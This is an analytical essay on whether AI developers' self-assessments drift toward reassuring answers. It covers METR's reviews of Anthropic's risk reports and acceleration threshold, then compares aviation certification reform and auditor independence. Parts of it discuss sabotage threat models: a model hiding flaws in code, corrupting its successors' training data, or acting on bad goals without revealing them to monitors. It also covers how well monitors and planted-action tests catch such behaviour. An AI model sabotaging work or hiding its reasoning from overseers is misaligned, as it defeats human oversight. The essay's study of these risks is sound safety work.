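Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July went to safety work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

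METR has also assessed other developers' models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a pre-release risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR's reviews of Anthropic are more useful for studying drift because they examine the company's own written argument and the evidence behind it.

### The sabotage report of 2025

In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

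METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR had read an unredacted copy of the report and an internal review by Anthropic staff, and had interviewed key employees. But it still relied on Anthropic's word for much of its assessment. Early on, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and it could not publish the answers. It also asked how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate, whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls, and a reviewer who cannot search the company's records has little way to test such answers.

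The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything that would reveal them. METR considered this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and the limits of Opus 4's abilities.

METR's review improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. Anthropic redacted relatively little, and METR considered the redactions justified.

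METR describes the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed conclusion. The difference may well be accidental, but readers can't tell without agreed ranges for these terms.

### The staff survey on Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered automated research. If a model could do R&D without people, a field such as weapons development or AI itself might advance faster than anyone could respond. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field.

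The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was "under 50%". Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant. One participant never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

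The answer options alone could hide a serious risk. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, they would all have chosen "under 50%". The survey would then have produced 16 noes, even though a 40% chance is far from "very low".

The sample was also too small to rule out much. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic could have learned more by asking 100 people for a percentage.

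The follow-up has the same weakness as the engineers' survey in the earlier example, because Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers. Anthropic explained in its system card for Opus 4.6, the technical document that accompanies the model's release, that it went back to the five respondents because several of them had given other answers that seemed hard to reconcile with their alarming ones.

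METR said it had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. All five may sincerely have changed their minds, but a one-sided recheck can still leave the count too low.

The missing answer matters less, since 15 noes and a blank are hardly different from 16 noes. Still, Anthropic counted the blank as a no, the reassuring answer, when it could have reported it as missing.

METR's doubts about surveys also come from its own research. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work. It gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated AI, since these developers overrated it. METR (2026) still considers surveys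 a useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can address questions that would be very hard to study in other ways.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The tests are the better evidence, because a company that had automated a field might not disclose it.

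Anthropic's answer was probably right, but its method might have produced the same answer for a more capable model. METR recommended a larger survey with more precise options, and other measures that would give earlier warning. It also pointed out that the report had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating AI research well before it could do all of that research alone.

### The twofold threshold

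Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for acceleration, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. An estimate just under a twofold speedup, rather than just over it, therefore gives the company more time before these safeguards are due.

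In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

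In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

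The review came out on 5 November together with METR's own estimate of the acceleration. To produce that estimate, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

#### What each number measures

Between August and November, Anthropic and METR published several figures for the acceleration, and not all of them measure the same thing.

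| Figure | Where it comes from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speed-up, as a lower bound |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before |
| 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | The same index, with newer unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR | The same comparison, with models from all developers |
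| About 2 (perhaps 1.3 to 3) | METR | An overall judgement about progress on well-specified tasks, from all the evidence |
| About 12 | Informal polls of Anthropic staff | How many times more productive people felt at their own work |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Analysts plot each model's score against its date and compare how steeply the scores rise before and after October 2025.

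New models can change the result even if the older scores stay the same. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. In the nine months after October 2025 it rises by 13, a rate of about 17 a year, so the acceleration is 1.7. Three months later, a new model scores another 6 points higher. The index has now risen by 19 points in a year, and the acceleration is 1.9. (The points are invented.)

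Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card, and that METR attributes the difference to newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment covered three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. METR dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. A model can help with research from that day on, even if it is never released to the public.

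The scores of the unreleased models also make a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely than a single jump. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. If the index in the example jumped by 9 points and otherwise rose by 10 a year, it would also gain 19 points in the first year. But over two years it would gain 29, and the acceleration would fall to about 1.5.

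METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty in the benchmarks' measurement of each model, but not uncertainty from the choice of models. METR also had to assume how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well. The threshold of two is well inside both ranges, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

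Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score across the industry began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so progress across the industry was already fast during that period. METR warns that the same period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case some of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

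METR also cautions that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR lists this among the reasons its finding could be overstated.

#### From faster staff to faster progress

The staff's figure of 12 is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If researchers spent half of a project working and half waiting for training runs, doing their work 12 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. Brinsa notes that employees voted in these polls with emoji reactions in Slack, a workplace chat program, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

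Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued from Anthropic's code output that researchers' productivity has plausibly more than doubled. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work used to take half the time, faster coding alone could at most double code output. A larger increase would mean the other work had sped up too. But when code becomes easier to write, people also write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa presents the argument as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

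According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration that AI causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

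This makes the threshold harder to apply. If the overall pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, which is below the threshold. If the overall pace rose to 2.5 times the old one, the same share puts AI's part at 2.2 times, which is above it. METR considers both plausible. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, as concluding from their report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

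#### Drift or honest revision

Most of the change between August and November looks like honest revision, because newly trained models had produced scores that were new evidence. Anthropic's published figures rose from "at least 1.5" to 1.7, closer to the threshold, whereas drift would have kept them away from it. Anthropic also invited METR to examine the question and gave it the data that produced the higher figure. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it had no earlier prediction to defend.

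The difference between the two versions of the August report is harder to explain, because both describe the same models at the same time and newer models can't be the reason. The public version gave firmer support than the private one to the conclusion that Anthropic was below its threshold. This resembles the German bank data, in which two estimates for the same company differed when only one of them affected a bank's capital.

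Anthropic could defend its public statement as accurate, since its central estimate was below the threshold of two and it thought the true value was probably lower still. But the estimate was just under the threshold and highly uncertain, which left a substantial chance that the true value was over it. Anthropic disclosed this in the private report, but in the public one it said that it had not yet reached the threshold.

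Confidentiality is a weaker defence. Exact figures for research speed could help a competitor, but "roughly two" reveals hardly more than "less than two".

Anthropic's motive is also less clear than a bank's. An aircraft manufacturer gains nothing from a high estimate of how often its flight controls fail, but an AI company may gain from appearing to improve its models very quickly, especially before it sells shares to the public, which Anthropic was planning to do in November 2026. The company's estimates could be biased low to postpone safeguards or high to impress investors, depending on who will read them.

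Besides that sentence in the report, three choices in the February survey also made the risk look lower: the coarse scale, the follow-up of only the alarming answers, and the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no. Each may have an innocent explanation, and METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. Still, all four errors or omissions made the risk look lower, as one would expect from drift. But these are the ones that critical reviewers noticed, and reviewers may pay less attention to mistakes that make a model look too dangerous.

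Someone with access to both the private and public versions of Anthropic's reports could run a better test. They could list every statement that differs and count how many changes move the reader toward the permitted side and how many move the reader away. If confidentiality were the only reason for the changes, neither direction should be much more common.

#### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

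METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of its forecasts.

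Outsiders can examine some of METR's conclusions much better than others. They can question the benchmark index, because METR published the main result and how it varied under other assumptions. They can do little to check METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, or its finding of no evidence for a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in the bottleneck finding, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

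Another reviewer might have read the same evidence differently. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the main estimate. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would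 be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That argument is convincing for technical details, such as which training methods have improved and by how much, but less so for Anthropic's estimate of how likely it is that the threshold has been crossed, since a competitor could do little with that estimate.

McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its policy. That report could resolve the main ambiguity in the threshold by stating whether only acceleration from AI counts, and over what period. If it relied on the same withheld data, it would do less to settle the estimate itself, because readers would have a second interpretation of evidence they can't see. thezvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report, which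 would let someone outside Anthropic and METR check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors.

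## Aviation reforms since 2020 and how far they carry over to AI

After the MAX crashes, Congress tightened the rules for delegated certification but kept the practice. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2020) became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers' employees may still make findings for the FAA, but the agency now has more control over who they are and must review certain information first. The Act also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law, enacted 24 days before the Lion Air crash, that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

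### Unit members and pressure

During the MAX's development, Boeing selected its own unit members. Under the Act, a manufacturer nominates a candidate, and the FAA has 30 days to approve or reject them. The FAA can withdraw its approval at any time, and it can't delegate these approvals back to the manufacturer. The rule covers everyone selected since January 2022.

The FAA can now veto appointments, but unit members still work for the manufacturer, its contractors or its suppliers. Checking qualifications would probably have made little difference to MCAS, where the problems were pressure and missing information. Under another provision, which addresses those problems more directly, neither the company nor the FAA may prohibit a unit member from talking to FAA staff. Boeing's guidelines had allowed direct contact only on technical matters.

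The Act also makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work, and supervisors who do so personally face a civil penalty. Interference means "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or the presence of other duties that conflict with the certification work. Some of the undue pressure that Boeing's unit members reported in 2016 may have been less overt. It would be hard to penalise a manager who hints that a delay will disappoint senior executives, or who ranks a stubborn engineer low for a pay rise.

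Unit members report interference to an office inside the company, which must investigate and pass the report on to the FAA. For hazards in general, the Act required the FAA to make manufacturers run a confidential reporting system and send the agency a summary at least twice a year. The FAA might have learned about some of the concerns that stayed inside Boeing from such a summary, although Boeing would have written it.

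### What manufacturers must disclose

An airliner manufacturer must now disclose to the FAA any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how the system works and how it can fail. MCAS fits that description. The duty applies whatever severity class the manufacturer assigns to a failure, so a manufacturer that wrongly classes a failure as only major still has to disclose the system and submit its safety assessment.

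Several other provisions correspond to particular ways in which information about MCAS failed to reach the people who needed it.

| What happened on the MAX | What the Act calls for |
|---|---|
| Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents | One document at the start that lists all new systems and planned changes |
| Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel | Several checkpoints at which the FAA considers whether a changed system has become novel |
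| Boeing did not update its safety assessment for the low-speed version | A new assessment after each significant design change |
| The assumptions behind the hazard assessment stayed in Boeing's files | FAA staff receive the data and assumptions |
| Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew manual | Manuals describe such systems and what to do when they fail |

A manufacturer that knowingly withholds this information faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying an airliner. The word "knowingly" also limits the penalty's effect on drift, because an engineer who sincerely considers a design change insignificant does not knowingly withhold anything. The FAA's power to refuse the certificate is a stronger incentive because it doesn't depend on proving what anyone knew.

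### Assumptions about pilots

The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates work on that feature. A feature is critical if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Routine tasks are exempt.

This rule is aimed at the kind of assumption that made MCAS look safe, but it is partly circular. Boeing classed an MCAS failure in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. If the FAA relies on the manufacturer's class to decide which assumptions to check, an optimistic enough assumption can lower the class so far that the FAA doesn't check the assumption. The rule would still have covered MCAS, because Boeing classed its failure as hazardous in another part of the flight envelope. The Act also reduces the problem by calling for FAA guidance to ensure appropriate review of any change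 classed as major or worse.

A separate provision bars the FAA from approving a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer shows that it used realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. Those assumptions must be based on test data or another form of validation and be in line with the scientific consensus. The ban takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations that follow from an expert review of such assumptions. Congress told the reviewers to consider failures that set off several, possibly conflicting, alerts. Boeing's simulator tests had left out such failures.

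No studies supported the four-second assumption, so it should fail this standard. But Boeing had some test data from its simulator sessions and could have offered them as validation. An FAA engineer would then have had to notice that the sessions left out the alerts.

Careful review takes staff with enough time and experience. The Act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain certification experts across the FAA. At an assumed $200,000 per person, that would pay for 135 people, while Boeing's ODA alone had about 1,500. Congress also prohibited paying FAA employees bonuses for meeting deadlines to issue certificates. This ban costs nothing and removes one incentive to approve documents without proper scrutiny.

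### The expert panel of 2024

The Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel on companies with delegated authority over airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The FAA convened it on 1 March 2023, more than two years late. The panel's 24 seats went to NASA, FAA staff, unions, airlines, other manufacturers and independent experts. If a majority voted for it, members could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so no single group could adopt one alone.

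The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA management, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first. Some employees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. The panel also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors and to pilots' views on design.

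These findings describe opportunities for retaliation but don't show how often it happened. The opportunities still matter for the quality of risk estimates, because a unit member who expects a lower salary after a difficult finding has a reason to avoid one, even if no manager intends to punish it. The panel concluded that the remaining opportunities affected how well unit members could do their work.

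In a September 2024 notice, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations. Boeing was to carry out 44 of them, the FAA seven, and both together the other two.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General also found continued reports of undue pressure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. He urged the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining any delegated authority. The FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025.

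### The door plug

In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The bolts that should have held it were missing. The accident involved a different part of oversight from the MCAS crashes. Elias explains that an airliner needs three approvals: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build it, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The FAA approved MCAS as part of type certification. The door plug's design included the bolts, but this aircraft did not match the design.

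The accident is hard to blame on delegation alone, because the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and was issuing them itself when this aircraft left the factory. A government inspector looking over a finished cabin can't see missing bolts behind a wall panel. To catch the mistake, someone had to watch the work or read accurate records of it.

### The return of Boeing's authority

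In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) reports that the agency had seen improvements in "most areas" it monitored, including policies against interference with unit members. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* adds that the FAA would keep monitoring Boeing throughout the three years.

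The FAA handled airworthiness certificates separately and returned Boeing's authority to issue them in two steps. It had withdrawn that authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). From 20 July 2026, it could issue them for all aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026). Both steps concern finished aircraft, so they don't show whether Boeing now analyses a new flight-control function more carefully than it analysed MCAS.

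Boeing partially resumed issuing certificates one day before the deadline for the criteria the Inspector General had requested. The FAA's statements of September 2025 and July 2026 specify no passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether Boeing met a standard the agency had set in advance.

The FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, which was a good way to test a delegated inspector. The same factory built both sets of aircraft, so if Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable production quality findings whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

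But the company knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and Boeing's inspectors may become less strict now that the trial has ended. The trial could also reveal little about rare faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side certified 250 aircraft and one aircraft in 500 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts. Only one such fault would be expected in the whole trial. Even if one side always caught such faults and the other never did, their findings would look much the same.

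### The argument from aviation to AI

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argues for private regulation of AI but uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. A government would set the safety outcomes and oversee a market of private regulators, and every AI company would have to buy the services of one. The paper examines four existing mixtures of public and private regulation. The MAX and the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis show the limits of such mixtures, while private certification of medical devices and British legal regulation offer more hopeful lessons.

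The MAX is only indirect evidence about their proposal, because their private regulators would be separate organisations, whereas Boeing's unit members were Boeing employees. The rating agencies are a closer parallel because they were separate companies, and they still failed. The proposal also needs a government that can tell whether a private regulator is achieving the required outcome. For delivery drones, the government could count crashes, but it can't wait for enough AI catastrophes to calculate a reliable rate. It would need an estimate of the risk, which might well have been written by someone with an interest in the answer.

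Brundage and colleagues argue that the record of other industries gives outsiders good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want independent auditors with deep access to confidential information. The MAX case supports that distrust, but a single percentage for how much Boeing certified itself, such as the 96% that critics sometimes quote, is poor evidence for it. The percentage depends on whether one counts parts, documents or tasks. JATR's initial 40%, for instance, is a share of certification plans. Even if the FAA had delegated only 5% of the documents, the result could have been the same if those for MCAS were among them.

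The general argument for bringing reforms like aviation's to AI is that companies tend to underrate the risks of their own products, that delegated checking failed to correct this on the MAX, and that AI developers also assess their own products, with less outside checking than Boeing had. The German bank data support the first of these claims better than the MAX does. The conclusion that AI needs such reforms is less secure, because aviation's reforms rely on institutions and knowledge that AI mostly lacks.

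#### Nobody delegated the power

Boeing's unit members exercised authority that belonged to the FAA, and the FAA could take it back, as it did with airworthiness certificates. Most AI developers hold no such authority, because most governments don't require approval for a model and so have no approval authority to delegate. Reforms that limit delegation would therefore have no effect on those developers.

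When a member of Boeing's delegated certification unit approved a document, the finding counted as the FAA's own, and foreign regulators and airlines could reasonably rely on it. A developer's AI risk report has no official status, so a careful reader has more reason to doubt it. This removes the danger that readers will trust the report because it carries a regulator's authority, but it also makes the lack of outside checking more serious.

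A government that wanted to approve AI models would also have to build the expertise first. Clark and Hadfield illustrate the gap in resources by noting that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. If the approving agency lacked staff, it would probably delegate much of the work to the developers and end up in the FAA's position.

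#### Severity classes and service records

The Act uses the terms "hazardous" and "catastrophic" to decide what a manufacturer must disclose and what the FAA must check. This works because the FAA has defined both terms. A similar law for AI would have to define its own severity classes. Otherwise, each developer could decide for itself whether a danger was serious enough to report.

When an aircraft has a feature that existing standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which set criteria meant to make the feature as safe as the existing rules would. This is manageable when only a few systems are new and the rest of the aircraft resembles thousands already in service. With a frontier model, nearly everything would need special conditions, and there would be no accepted level of safety to match.

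The lack of service records is a smaller difference than it seems. The MAX analysis failed in its assumptions about how pilots would behave in a rare emergency, where Boeing had little data. Developers rely on similar assumptions when they count on employees to notice that an AI agent is misbehaving. They can test this more cheaply than Boeing could test pilots, by planting harmful actions among the agent's ordinary work. To show with 95% confidence that employees catch at least 99% of harmful actions, a developer would have to plant about 300 and have employees catch them all. To avoid repeating Boeing's mistake in the simulator, the tests would need to resemble real working conditions, including fatigue and a long run of harmless alerts.

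#### Models that change within months

A type certificate usually stays valid indefinitely, although amendments can change the design a great deal. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company may change the model, the software around it or the way people use it. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out in November 2026 and assessed the models the company had in mid-July.

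The Act's timetable would be too slow for AI. The FAA must audit each ODA once every seven years, and the expert panel reported more than three years after Congress ordered it. But the principle that would have helped with MCAS, reassessing after each significant change, can be applied on a faster timetable. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching explicit assumptions to every audit finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model is safe because only employees can use it would expire on the day the model is released to the public.

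Someone still has to decide which changes are significant, and a developer under pressure to release a model could decide that its latest change is not, as Boeing did with MCAS. A rule set in advance, such as requiring a new assessment whenever a model's score on a chosen test rises by a given amount, would give the developer less discretion, but it would miss dangers that the test doesn't measure.

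### Which reforms need a power to refuse

Some of aviation's reforms work only if a regulator can refuse approval. Others need a law that someone enforces, and a few need only a developer's cooperation.

| Aviation reform | What it depends on | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA approves unit members | Power to refuse approval | A regulator accepts risk reports only from assessors it has approved |
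| The FAA validates assumptions before it delegates work | Power to refuse approval | A model's release waits until a regulator has checked the main assumptions |
| Supervisors face penalties for interference | A law and an agency to enforce it | Fines for managers who press employees to lower a risk estimate |
| Manufacturers disclose dangerous features and later changes | A law and an agency to enforce it | Developers must report new evidence that would change a published estimate |
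| An expert panel can demand unredacted records | A law, or a contract that the company can't end at will | Outside reviewers choose which records to read |
| Manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots | Cooperation, though a law makes it more reliable | Developers measure how often employees notice misbehaviour |
| FAA employees earn no bonuses for meeting deadlines | A decision by the employer | The authors of a risk report earn no bonus for an on-time launch |

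A developer could adopt the last two reforms this year without waiting for a government. But a company can end voluntary measures when they become inconvenient. Anthropic ended METR's check of its computing power midway. Boeing could not have ended the expert panel's review in the same way, because the panel had a legal right to the records.

A disclosure law could also be quite useful without a licensing system. If Anthropic had been required in August to publish its private estimate of the speed-up from AI, readers could have seen how close the estimate was to the threshold, even if no official had the power to stop anything. But neither such a law nor critical readers could make the company wait for the answer before training its next model.

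The power to refuse helps only if the regulator is willing to use it and knows enough to insist. The NRC was unwilling to use it at Davis-Besse, and the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to insist.

The comparison between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's doesn't require the power to refuse approval, and it may work better for AI than for aircraft. Outsiders could recheck Anthropic's task ratings in the same way. Suppose they rated a random sample of 1,000 tasks without seeing the ratings from Anthropic's models, and judged that Claude led 30% of them, compared with 26% in Anthropic's ratings. If both used the same standard, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100.

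## Independence: who chooses, pays and checks the assessor

A recheck of Anthropic's task ratings would be of little use if Anthropic could choose the raters and drop the ones who disagreed with it. A company can influence an assessor in several ways even if the assessor works for a different organisation, which is the usual test of independence. Preventing one kind of influence does not prevent the others.

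| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The company does not choose the assessor | It hires someone it expects to be lenient |
| The pay covers the work and does not depend on the result | The assessor skips tests, or loses money by reporting bad news |
| The company cannot withdraw the work | It ends a review that is going badly |
| The two share no other business | The assessor worries about losing a larger contract |
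| The company does not set the method | It steers the tests away from weak points |
| The company does not control publication | Readers see only the favourable results |
| Someone rechecks the assessor's work | Careless or invented findings go unnoticed |

The choice of assessor matters even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five engineers would estimate a machine's failure rate at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per million hours, and the limit is 5. A company that can predict their estimates hires the engineer who will say 2. If someone else picks the engineer at random, the expected estimate is 6. Random selection removes the bias from the company's choice, but the engineers still disagree, so the machine would pass two times in five.

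Many assessors meet some of these conditions and fail others. Since 2002, a separate body has decided who may audit US public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. But the audited company still hires and pays the auditor, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues point out in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

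Credit rating agencies use their own methods and publish their own ratings, but many charge the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged the companies while the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

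Peer reviewers of nuclear risk models follow a published standard, but licensees pay them. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact the evidence, and it ended one of the checks midway. Boeing selected, employed and paid the members of its certification unit, so they failed most of the conditions for independence.

Giving the assessor full control of the method is not ideal either. A single scoring choice made METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20. If a third party fixes the method in advance, the developer and the assessor both have less discretion, and someone else can repeat the work.

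### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

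Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that the scheme covered around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

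- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

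Rechecking even one visit in five helps deter auditors from inventing results. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits, there is an 89% chance that someone will recheck at least one of them.

#### What the auditors reported

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that the ordinary reports were very inaccurate for airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it, but the colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

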